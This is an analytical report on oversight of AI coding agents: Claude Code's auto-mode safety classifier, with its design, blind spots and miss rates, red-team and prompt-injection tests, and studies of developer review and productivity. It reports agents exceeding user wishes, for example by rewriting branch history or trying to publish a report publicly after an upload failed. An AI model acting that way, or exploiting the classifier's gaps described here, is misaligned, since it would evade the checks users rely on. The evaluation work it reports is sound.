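Many users had already removed most of their prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed every command that runs code in a language such as Python, and such code can do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. For the users who ran those sessions, switching to auto mode adds a check.

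### What the classifier sees

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains that the agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, without a check by the classifier. The user can review and undo those edits through version control. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and file changes outside the project. Both of the Auckland agent's edits would have gone ahead unchecked. Auto mode is meant to prevent damage such as deleted data or leaked passwords, not to find bugs.

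For each action it reviews, the classifier receives the user's messages and the record of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Without the explanations, the agent can't persuade the classifier to accept a risky step. Command output is left out because it may contain hostile instructions planted in a web page or file. The agent still reads that output, so a separate program scans it and adds a warning to the agent's context if something looks suspicious.

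The classifier missed more actions that went beyond what the user wanted when Anthropic included the explanations and command output. It missed the fewest when it saw only the agent's actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Selecting part of the context worked best, as it did for the models in *Compressing Code Context*. However, the selected context doesn't always show where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier has no way to check whether the agent looked the number up or guessed it.

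The check has two stages. A fast filter answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the model considers the same material again, this time with written reasoning. Anthropic gave these error rates in March:

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
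| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The rate could also be higher than measured, because the set leaves out any actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic took these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

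In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request, for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, an independent commentary by thezvi from April, also calls auto mode not entirely safe, though much safer than turning the prompts off.

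Agents can also overstep when requests are vague. Playtech.ro's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* reports on a study that gave three coding agents 2,208 deliberately incomplete requests for work on servers and deployments. The agents crossed at least one limit in 56% to 68% of runs. The article also describes a study in which Claude Code took no unrequested actions when its instructions included a sentence about getting the user's consent, but took them in 17.1% of runs without that sentence. Both studies used test scenarios, so these rates don't describe ordinary work, but the second shows that losing one sentence, as might happen during compaction, can change how often an agent takes actions nobody requested.

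Anthropic has changed the classifier since March, after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and reported which ones the classifier missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about the coding environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier still doesn't use the agent's explanations, so the useful additions were facts that didn't depend on trusting the agent.

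### When control returns to the user

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, and it can ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In March, it shut the session down instead if no user interface was available.

At a false positive rate of 0.4%, about 5,000 reviewed actions would produce 20 mistaken blocks, so ordinary work should seldom reach that limit. The limit of three blocks in a row is easier to reach by mistake, because an agent that rewords and retries a harmless command may be wrongly blocked each time.

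The false positive rate also matters when judging whether the classifier is useful. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is doing real work. But if a session had 26 harmless actions for the classifier to review, the chance of at least one mistaken block would be

1 − 0.996²⁶ = 0.10

so false alarms alone could produce Gusto's figure. Whether they did depends on how many actions its sessions contained and on the classifier's current error rate.

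A user who gets control back may have followed very little of the session. Anthropic doesn't report how often users then approve an action the classifier has just blocked. If they approve blocked actions as readily as others, handing control back adds little protection.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on these plans the following week, and later for enterprise customers, after a notice to their administrators. The published test data covers only Claude Code, not the other apps.

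### How far the comparison holds

Anthropic ran the study, sells Claude Code, and benefits when agents work longer without interruption. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be chance. The main uncertainty is whether the paid testers behaved like developers at work.

The testers had little reason to be careful, because the code wasn't theirs and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer who might delete her own company's customer records would probably check commands more carefully. But even someone four times as likely as the testers to block a dangerous command would block only 54% of them.

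The planted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch than real ones, because they were clearly dangerous. An agent that oversteps in real use is usually trying to solve the user's problem, so its action can look like a sensible next step. For those cases, the 83% that the classifier caught in March is probably a better guide, despite the small sample and the later changes.

None of this shows that the classifier is better than a person who reads each prompt carefully. Anthropic said in March that for such a person auto mode is "arguably a regression", and in August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People might do much better if they saw one prompt a day instead of a hundred, but the experiment didn't test that.

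Anthropic's data from real use is weaker evidence. The company looked at sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had requested them. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a live database and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

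Users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Someone working on a live database has good reason to keep manual approval, and Anthropic encourages this. Sessions with manual approval may therefore have had more opportunities for serious harm.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, serious harm would be equally common across all sessions in both modes. That could happen if the safety system also flags attempts that the classifier then blocks, since these would add harmless sessions to the flagged auto mode group.

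In a separate test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios with hostile instructions ten times each against three Claude models. No attack succeeded in auto mode, but the average success rate was only 0.09% even with permission checks turned off. If each model faced all 720 attempts, that is two successes in 2,160. The test therefore shows more about the models' resistance to attack than about the classifier, since auto mode had almost nothing to improve.

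The evidence supports using auto mode instead of approving prompts out of habit or running with no checks, but not instead of carefully reviewing an irreversible action beforehand.

### Approving a plan instead

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to single actions. In the August data, Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers a likely reason. In about 400,000 sessions, a model identified the important decisions and judged who had made them. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. Each user message led to about ten actions on average. The accounting team's developer probably has an opinion on whether to change the date function but may have none on which command the agent uses to find it.

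The 39% doesn't show that people catch bad plans. Users may reject a plan only to ask for a small change, and Anthropic didn't test how many would notice a deliberately faulty one.

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025 and found that they put a lot of work into planning. The developers divided tasks into small pieces and discussed the approach with the agent, and one wrote the most important lines of code himself when the agent's plan kept missing the point. They rarely watched the agent work. The researchers suspect that the tasks were too small to need watching. Some developers had also found that correcting an agent partway through a task was unreliable, and one preferred to stop it and start again with a better prompt.

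Some of their shortcuts were risky. Several developers assumed the agent had followed its plan, and several took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Without the failing tax test, either shortcut would have led a developer to accept the Auckland agent's first edit.

A plan also can't cover what an agent does when something unexpected happens. In a session at Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. Even a careful review of the original plan would not have warned a developer of this, so approving plans doesn't remove the need to check actions.

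Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all the interviews took place before agents commonly ran for hours. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed developers a year later, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. Longer tasks may have made watching more common, or developers may overstate how much they watch.

### Check-ins that depend on past decisions

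A developer may want to approve every change to the tax module but none to the documentation. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a coding agent designed to learn such preferences. They first surveyed 21 engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted it to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened.

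Hedwig applies fixed rules first, such as a ban on changing certain folders. For other actions, it calculates a score from 13 features, including the size of the change, its security risk and the developer's earlier approvals and refusals:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₃*x*₁₃

Each *x* is a feature, and each *w* is a weight that changes slightly after every decision the developer makes. The score *p* roughly estimates how likely the developer is to approve the action. If the score is high, the action goes ahead and appears only in the summary at the end of the session. If it is middling, the action goes ahead with a short note, and if it is low, Hedwig asks the developer first. If a developer refused several edits to the date library, Hedwig would be more likely to ask about later edits there. The language model is never given these scores, so it can't use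 them when proposing an action.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on 11 file changes, using simulated developers with a made-up history of approvals. For comparison, they gave Claude Code the same preferences, written as rules. They used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to decide which changes needed a check-in.

| Simulated developer | Agent | Check-ins | Needed check-ins made |
|---|---|---|---|
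| Cautious | Hedwig | 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Cautious | Claude Code with rules | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | 4 | None needed |
| Permissive | Claude Code with rules | 0 | None needed |

Hedwig caught everything the cautious developer would have wanted to see, but it also asked the permissive developer four unnecessary questions. The test covered only 11 changes and involved no real developers, so it shows that the method can work but doesn't establish how well.

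The bigger problem is that Hedwig learns from approvals. In the test, a developer who approved at least 90% of requests counted as someone who wanted fewer check-ins. Claude Code users approve 97% on average, and the paid testers approved 86% of commands they should have blocked. If Hedwig treated habitual approval as trust, it could remove the check-ins that a careless reviewer most needs. It keeps some check-ins regardless of a developer's history, such as those for changes to the structure of a program's public interface, and it records how carefully a developer reviews changes. The test didn't show whether these features are enough to prevent this.

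### Careful with code, less careful with actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* asked 203 developers how they review an agent's code and actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference isn't statistically significant. Respondents were most careful about letting an agent read passwords and other sensitive files, which 21% often approved without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet and outside services.

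Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. For six of the seven types of action, developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers did. A survey can't show why, but perhaps people who depend heavily on agents see more incidents and also have too many prompts to read.

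Developers who gave their agents more freedom didn't compensate with other safeguards. The researchers compared autonomy in 11 kinds of work with the use of various safeguards and found no significant link in any of 110 comparisons. The habit of checking code did seem to extend to actions, as developers who inspected the changed lines were less likely to approve four types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files.

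Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have few records to consult if they discovered damage later. In July 2026, OpenAI moved towards monitoring sequences of agent actions rather than only single actions.

The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample isn't representative. The researchers recruited people through social media and a paid research platform, and excluded 251 responses completed too quickly. These problems affect the comparison between code review and action approval less, because the same people answered both sets of questions.

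Much of the supervision respondents described falls outside any permission system. About a third said they intervened when an agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. More did so because it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). An agent can make all three mistakes through ordinary edits to project files, which auto mode allows without a check.

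## Code review at a company that set out to double its output

Review of the finished pull request is usually the last chance to catch a mistake that an agent makes through ordinary edits. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company asked its engineers to double their productivity within a year by adopting AI. The company measured success by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

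The company supplied the data and its AI tool logs but took no part in the analysis. It did not limit spending on its two main tools, Cursor and Claude Code. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests had an internal label marking them as AI-created.

The company reached its target. Merged pull requests per engineer were 2.31 times as high in April 2026 as in early 2025. Three other growth figures are easy to confuse:

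| Measure | Growth |
|---|---|
| Pull requests in the whole company | 3.1× |
| Pull requests per active developer (from 21.2 to 44.3 a month) | 2.09× |
| Estimated effect of AI on a developer's own output, at April 2026 usage | 1.46× |

The company also had about 1.5 times as many active developers, which is the first figure divided by the second. New staff don't explain the rise in output per developer, since the 246 people active throughout the study raised their output 2.3-fold. The third figure is the main estimate of AI's contribution, and it leaves out changes that affected everyone at the company.

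### Comparing developers with their own past

Developers who started using AI early were already submitting far more pull requests than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would attribute that existing gap to AI. He et al. therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's output changed instead of how much each group produced.

Suppose a developer submits 20 pull requests a month before she starts using AI and 30 afterwards. Over the same months, colleagues without AI go from 20 to 24. Her output grows by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, a gain of 25%. The design is staggered because developers started using AI in different months. This helps separate the effect of AI from the effect of the mandate, which applied to everyone from the same date.

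The baseline regression is

log(*y*ᵢₜ) = *α*ᵢ + *β*₁Adoptedᵢₜ + *β*₂Postₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

- *y*ᵢₜ is the number of pull requests by developer *i* in month *t*.
- *α*ᵢ is the developer's own usual level.
- Adoptedᵢₜ is 1 in months when the logs show that the developer used an AI tool, and 0 otherwise.
- Postₜ is 1 in months after the mandate, and 0 before.
- *β*₁ and *β*₂ are the effects of using AI and of the period after the mandate.
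- *ε*ᵢₜ is whatever the other terms don't explain.

The left side of the equation is a logarithm, so a coefficient *b* multiplies output by e*ᵇ*. The estimate for *β*₁ is 0.354, which means 42% more pull requests, and the estimate for *β*₂ is 0.093, which means about 10% more.

These numbers measure the effect of AI only if the adopters' output would otherwise have changed in step with their colleagues'. The adopters' output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports this assumption but can't prove it, because a developer might start using AI in the same month she starts working longer hours.

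Another weakness of the regression is that it also uses earlier adopters as a comparison group for later ones, as *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains. If the earlier adopters' output is still rising because of AI, the comparison understates AI's effect on the later adopters. The survey *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) gives an example in which every true effect is positive but one of these comparisons comes out negative.

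Two methods that avoid this bias estimate gains of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. This is surprising, because removing the bias should normally raise the estimate. He and colleagues explain that output rose steeply across the company in early 2026, even among people who hadn't yet adopted AI, and that these methods treat the whole rise as a general change over time rather than an effect of AI. But if output rose among people who hadn't adopted AI, either something else raised it or some of them were using AI that the logs missed. Some evidence points to unrecorded use, since 36 of the 113 developers classified as never using AI had submitted at least one pull request with the AI label. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

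### A 12% jump, then growth with use

A single on/off variable can't show whether the gain grows, so He and colleagues added the number of AI-written lines each developer had accumulated by the previous month. Their preferred version also replaces Postₜ with a separate term for every calendar month. In that version, starting to use AI immediately raises a developer's pull requests by about 12%, and accumulated use raises the gain to 46% by April 2026.

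The growth may be less gradual than it sounds, because the model uses the logarithm of accumulated lines. The 46% corresponds to roughly 50,000 AI-written lines:

0.11 + 0.025 × ln(50,001) = 0.38, and e^0.38 = 1.46

The first thousand AI-written lines add about 19%, and the next 49,000 add only another 10%. An agent can write a thousand lines in a day, so much of the "gain from use" could be a slightly delayed effect of adoption. Causation may also run the other way, since developers who submit more code accumulate more AI-written lines.

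In a month-by-month estimate, output was 1.51 times its earlier level three months after adoption, 1.55 times at six months and 1.99 times at nine. The doubling came in the tenth month of use. The estimate adjusts for the mandate but not for each calendar month, so it includes some of the company-wide rise in early 2026. The nine-month figure also comes only from people who had adopted AI by July 2025, since nobody else had used it that long.

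Better models could also explain part of the growth. Three major models were released during the study period, and He and colleagues tried to estimate how much each one changed output. They found drops of 12% and 19% for the first two and a rise of 85% for the third. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to cut output by 21%. The data therefore can't separate the effect of practice with the tools from the effect of improvements in the tools.

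The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, so there is little sign that developers met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Some of the extra lines may be padding, since agents wrote verbose code in *SlopCodeBench*. Developers were also active on about one more day per month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

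As output grew, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request.

### Who reviewed the extra pull requests

While pull requests grew 3.1-fold, the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. Reviewers became more numerous at about the same rate as authors, but each author was submitting twice as much. The company responded mainly by automating reviews:

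| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| At least one automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

People reviewed 2.4 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025. For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had 310 in April 2026, and people reviewed 89 of the 100 and 211 of the 310. But the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to 99. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer left a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

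Automated review didn't make careful human review any faster. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge for all pull requests rose to 66 hours in 2025, then fell in 2026. For those that received written human comments, it peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure fell because more pull requests were merged without such comments.

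He and colleagues also compared AI-labeled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month. After the mandate, the AI-labeled ones changed about 56% more lines. After adjusting for size, they still received 9% more human comments and took 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so reviewers may have needed more time to understand them rather than found more to correct. However, the company controls how the label is applied, and labeled changes may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture.

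The company study didn't measure how many bugs the automated reviewers caught. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on pull requests known to have introduced a bug. Hao He, the first author of the company study, also worked on this paper. On 1,000 open-source tasks, the best agent's top five comments identified 71.9% of the bugs. That agent used Claude Opus 5, which was released after the company study ended. With Opus 4.6, the newest Claude model in the company study's period, the figure was 47.7%.

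Bug detection was up to 25.5% lower on 800 tasks from two large private repositories than on the open-source projects. Only 23% of the bugs in the private repositories were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required checking other code, running the program or knowing the project. The difference in visibility accounted for about a fifth of the drop. A company that replaces human reviewers may therefore lose people who know things about the project that the changed lines don't show.

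*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) gives a lower estimate, with the strongest agent finding only about a third of known defects. The two benchmarks use different bugs, so comparing their results doesn't show which is closer to a company's experience.

### What reverts and later fixes can miss

If weaker review had let many more bugs through, developers should have had to undo or fix more changes. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. AI-labeled pull requests were more likely than others to be followed within a week by a bug fix from the same developer, but they were also more likely to be followed by a new feature, and the two increases didn't differ significantly. Developers who made AI-labeled changes seem to have been busier afterwards, without spending a larger share of their time on fixes.

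These results count against a sudden collapse in quality, but both measures are coarse. Suppose an agent at the accounting company changed the shared date function and broke the tax reports, which no test covered. The accountants might notice when the next quarterly return is due, and a developer on the tax team might repair the tax module without undoing the original change. That repair would not be a revert, and the study would not count it as a later fix because it included only fixes by the same author, in the same repository, within 7 or 14 days.

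The measure of later fixes is also noisy. About 45% of all merged pull requests were followed by a fix from the same author within a week, and most of those fixes probably had nothing to do with the earlier change. The classification relied on titles and branch names, which didn't reveal the type of work in a third of cases.

Even if the revert rate is stable, customers can face more failures as the number of pull requests grows. At a 2% rate, 100 pull requests include two reverts and 310 include about six. For individual developers, reverts rose by an estimated 1.4 times while all pull requests rose 1.8 times.

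Comparing reverts by label is an even weaker measure of quality. AI-labeled pull requests were less likely to be reverts of earlier changes, but this doesn't show that other developers were less likely to revert them. A team can also roll a live service back to an earlier version without submitting a pull request. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* quotes an expert, Harvey, who says that heavier AI use goes with more of these rollbacks.

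Neither reverts nor quick fixes measure how easy the code is to change later. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, people were much better than agents at catching maintainability problems, while agents did better on severe bugs. The switch to automated review may therefore have let through more maintainability problems, which these two measures are least likely to show.

### Why older repositories gained so little

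In repositories created since 2022, developers submitted 44% more pull requests after adopting AI. In older repositories, the gain was 12% and not statistically significant. The difference between the groups is significant (*p* < 0.01), but the gain in older repositories could still be sizable, because a coefficient of 0.117 with *p* above 0.10 has a 95% confidence interval that extends to at least 29%.

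Missing context is a natural explanation. In METR's randomized trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers working on mature projects they knew well took 19% longer when they could use AI. Some said the AI lacked context they had never written down. One gave the example of a line that had to stay because of an odd backward-compatibility case. In an old repository, more of the reasons behind the code may exist only in people's memories.

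Other explanations fit the same numbers:

- **Technology.** The company's newer repositories use more modern tools, which models may know better. Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?*, estimates gains of 10% to 25% in popular programming languages and about zero in rare ones. He is a co-author of the company study, and his slides call these figures rough guidelines.
- **Code quality.** *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) found that a model wrote better tests for well-structured code, and *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) found that agents were better at maintaining moderately healthy code than at repairing badly degraded code. Old code isn't always bad, but it has had longer to deteriorate.
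- **The kind of work.** A developer interviewed in *Beyond the Commit* (2026) said that 70% to 80% of the time on existing code goes into reading and only 10% to 20% into writing. If writing takes 20% of the time and AI makes it twice as fast, output rises by 1/(0.8 + 0.1), or 11%. This is close to the 12% in the study, though the match may be a coincidence.
- **A shift in effort.** Developers may have used their new tools to start new projects. Pull requests would then rise mainly in new repositories even if AI helped equally in both.

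The company's data aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right, because they cover pull requests and tool use but not which files the agents opened or what knowledge they lacked. Comparing old and new repositories that use the same language would help isolate the effect of technology. To test for missing context, developers would have to write down what they know about an old repository and give those notes to the agent for a random half of the tasks.

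Yang and colleagues offer indirect evidence that context matters. Repository size had no significant effect on whether a review agent found a bug, but the odds of finding it were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines. This result is about reviewing code and may not apply to writing it.

### Self-selection and the value of a pull request

Developers at the company chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) dealt with a similar problem in data on 16,223 Microsoft engineers. It compared each engineer's weeks with one another to remove lasting differences in skill, and adjusted for time spent coding and browsing because engineers may use AI most in weeks when they are busy anyway. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest weeks of Copilot use than in weeks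 without it.

Two further checks support the view that the effect is real. Using AI in programs such as Word and Excel didn't predict more pull requests, and teammates' output was barely higher in weeks when an engineer used Copilot heavily. But engineers may still have used Copilot most when their tasks suited it.

Random assignment would solve the problem of self-selection if developers accepted it. When METR (2026) repeated its trial from August 2025, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for returning participants and 4% less for new ones, and neither result was clearly different from zero. But 30% to 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR thinks this made the benefit look smaller than it was. At the company, self-selection more likely made the benefit look larger, because people who expected to benefit could adopt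 first.

The setting was also unusually favorable, with unlimited tool budgets, many new repositories and strong support from management. He and his colleagues think their estimate is closer to an upper limit than to an industry average. A company with mostly old code and a fixed budget should expect less.

Even a true doubling of pull requests doesn't necessarily double the amount of useful software. Denisov-Blanch describes another company where, after it adopted AI, pull requests rose 14% and rework grew 2.6-fold, but "effective output", as scored by a model trained to imitate expert reviewers, rose only 1%.

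Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same narrowing among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Three generations of AI tools together led to 2.5 times as many pull requests but only 1.3 times as many releases. They attribute the gap to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. He and colleagues, who studied the company, had no release records or issue-tracker data, so they couldn't measure how much of its extra code reached customers.

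## How GitHub reviewers treat code written by agents

Human review became less common at the company as its output grew. Anyone can check whether the same happens in public GitHub projects, because each pull request shows who reviewed it, whether they approved it and what they wrote. Approvals and comments are hard to interpret, though, because the record doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the code.

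### How many pull requests a person reviews

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) counted human reviews in 2,135 repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks.

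The study counted a change as AI-written if it had a trace that agents leave, such as a "Generated with Claude Code" line or a branch name starting with "codex/". About 17% of pull requests had such traces by the second quarter of 2026. The true share is higher, because some tools leave no traces and some merge methods erase the traces that others leave. The "non-AI" group therefore contains an unknown amount of AI-written code.

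People reviewed about 80% of non-AI pull requests, roughly the same as in early 2024. The monthly review rate for AI-written pull requests was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight each repository by its number of core contributors instead of its number of pull requests. In June 2026, for example, people reviewed 71% of AI-written pull requests and 79% of others, but both rates were 78% with contributor weighting. The gap seems to come mainly from repositories that merge many AI-written changes for the size of their team.

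Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter, or more than three a day. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024, but under 30% in every month from February 2026 and 20% in June. Bodkin and colleagues call the accounts "fleet operators", a name that suggests people running many agents, but they defined the group by volume alone and didn't check whether its members used AI. In repositories active in every quarter of the study, the June rate was 44%, so much of the drop comes from repositories that were not active throughout.

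These accounts still matter for oversight. In June they merged 15% of all pull requests but, judging by the monthly counts, about 39% of those that no person had reviewed.

A formal review can be a single click, so the researchers also counted inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines. Comments per thousand lines fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026. Their totals also make it possible to calculate comments per pull request, which fell much less:

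| Merged pull requests with a human review | Average lines changed | Comments per 1,000 lines | Comments per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-AI, early 2024 | 366 | 3.96 | 1.45 |
| Non-AI, June 2026 | 603 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| AI-written, June 2026 | 772 | 1.44 | 1.11 |

Comments per non-AI pull request fell by about a quarter while the average length grew by 65%, so the drop in comments per line comes more from longer changes than from reviewers writing less. Reviewers may still be paying less attention to each line, but the line counts include generated files that nobody needs to read closely. AI-written pull requests were longer than the others but received as many comments each.

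### Approving more and commenting less

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether individual reviewers become less careful with practice, which averages across repositories can't show. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in 2025. Their 11,429 reviews come from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. The main agents were GitHub Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor.

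These reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% of the time in the last tenth. Reviewers can also comment without giving a verdict, so the remaining reviews were not all rejections. In the first tenth, 11.2% of reviews requested changes and the other 61% only commented.

Yu and colleagues also split each reviewer's history into an early and a late half, with approval rates of 30.1% and 36.8%. This 6.7-point increase reflects the same rise as the 14.5-point increase between the first and last tenths, but it is smaller because each half includes reviews from the middle of the period. Averaging the first five tenths and the last five gives similar rates, 29.3% and 36.7%. They also report that requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6% between the halves, but those are the values for the first and last tenths. Averaging the tenths in each half gives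 about 9% and 7%.

The rise in approval is very unlikely to be due to chance. It also isn't due to just a few reviewers, since 52% became more approving from the first half to the second, while 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change. It is harder to tell whether reviewers had become careless after many uneventful reviews (habituation) or had good reason to trust the agents more.

The researchers favor habituation as the explanation because inline comments fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The researchers argue that if reviewers had simply gained justified trust, they would have approved more often but inspected the code just as closely.

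But a comment usually points out a problem, so better code would receive fewer comments even from an equally careful reader. Approvals also need fewer comments than other reviews. Suppose that approvals never had inline comments and that all other reviews always had the same average number. The share of other reviews fell from 72.1% to 57.6%, which would cut comments per review by

1 − 57.6/72.1 = 20%

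without anyone reading less carefully. Some approvals do include comments, so the real effect is probably smaller, but it could still explain much of the 22%.

The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes time spent waiting for a reviewer, so reviewers could have spent less time reading even though the total rose.

Yu and colleagues rule out some simpler explanations. The agents' pull requests didn't get smaller. Reviewers didn't become more lenient overall, since approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. That fall has no clear explanation, but developers may have begun giving their easier tasks to agents, which would raise approval of agent code and lower approval of the rest.

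The researchers also conclude that a reviewer's experience explains the trend better than the calendar date. This is hard to establish because both increase with every review, and the data include only 17 reviews from the typical reviewer. All four agents received updates during 2025, and nobody measured whether their code got better. Only Copilot shows a rise in approval that is clearly above zero.

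The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers approved more agent code as they gained experience, but not that they missed more bugs. An experiment like the permission-prompt one could test for this by planting known bugs in pull requests and comparing how many bugs reviewers catch at the start and after fifty reviews.

The researchers recommend rotating reviewers, auditing long runs of approvals and showing reviewers how their approval rates have changed. Auditing approvals would take little effort and could provide the missing evidence about quality. Rotation is riskier, because the regular reviewer may be the only person who remembers that the tax module calls the date function.

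### What reviewers want besides passing tests

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports identical figures for its sample, so the two papers almost certainly cover the same respondents and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

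The survey asked how likely respondents were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed the project's automatic tests. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely":

| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behavior | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that shouldn't change behavior | 52.3% | 19.7% |
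| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several operations at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login and security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Few respondents considered passing tests sufficient for the riskiest types of change, whether a human or an AI wrote the code. Their answers for human and AI code differed most for restructuring. That makes sense because whoever restructures code is claiming that its behavior hasn't changed, and tests can confirm this only for the behavior they cover.

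Authorship may have a smaller effect than appears in the table. The question about AI-written code always came second and asked specifically about additional explanation from a person, which may have prompted respondents to want it.

In the second paper, 61% of reviewers said they required more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. For AI-written code, 55% said reasoning through critical cases themselves most often convinces them to approve, compared with 29% for human-written code. If they were unsure about part of a change and had no time to check it, 44% would block an AI-written pull request and 19% would block a human-written one. Unclear ownership was also a more common reason to pause a review of AI-written code (29%) than of human-written code (15%).

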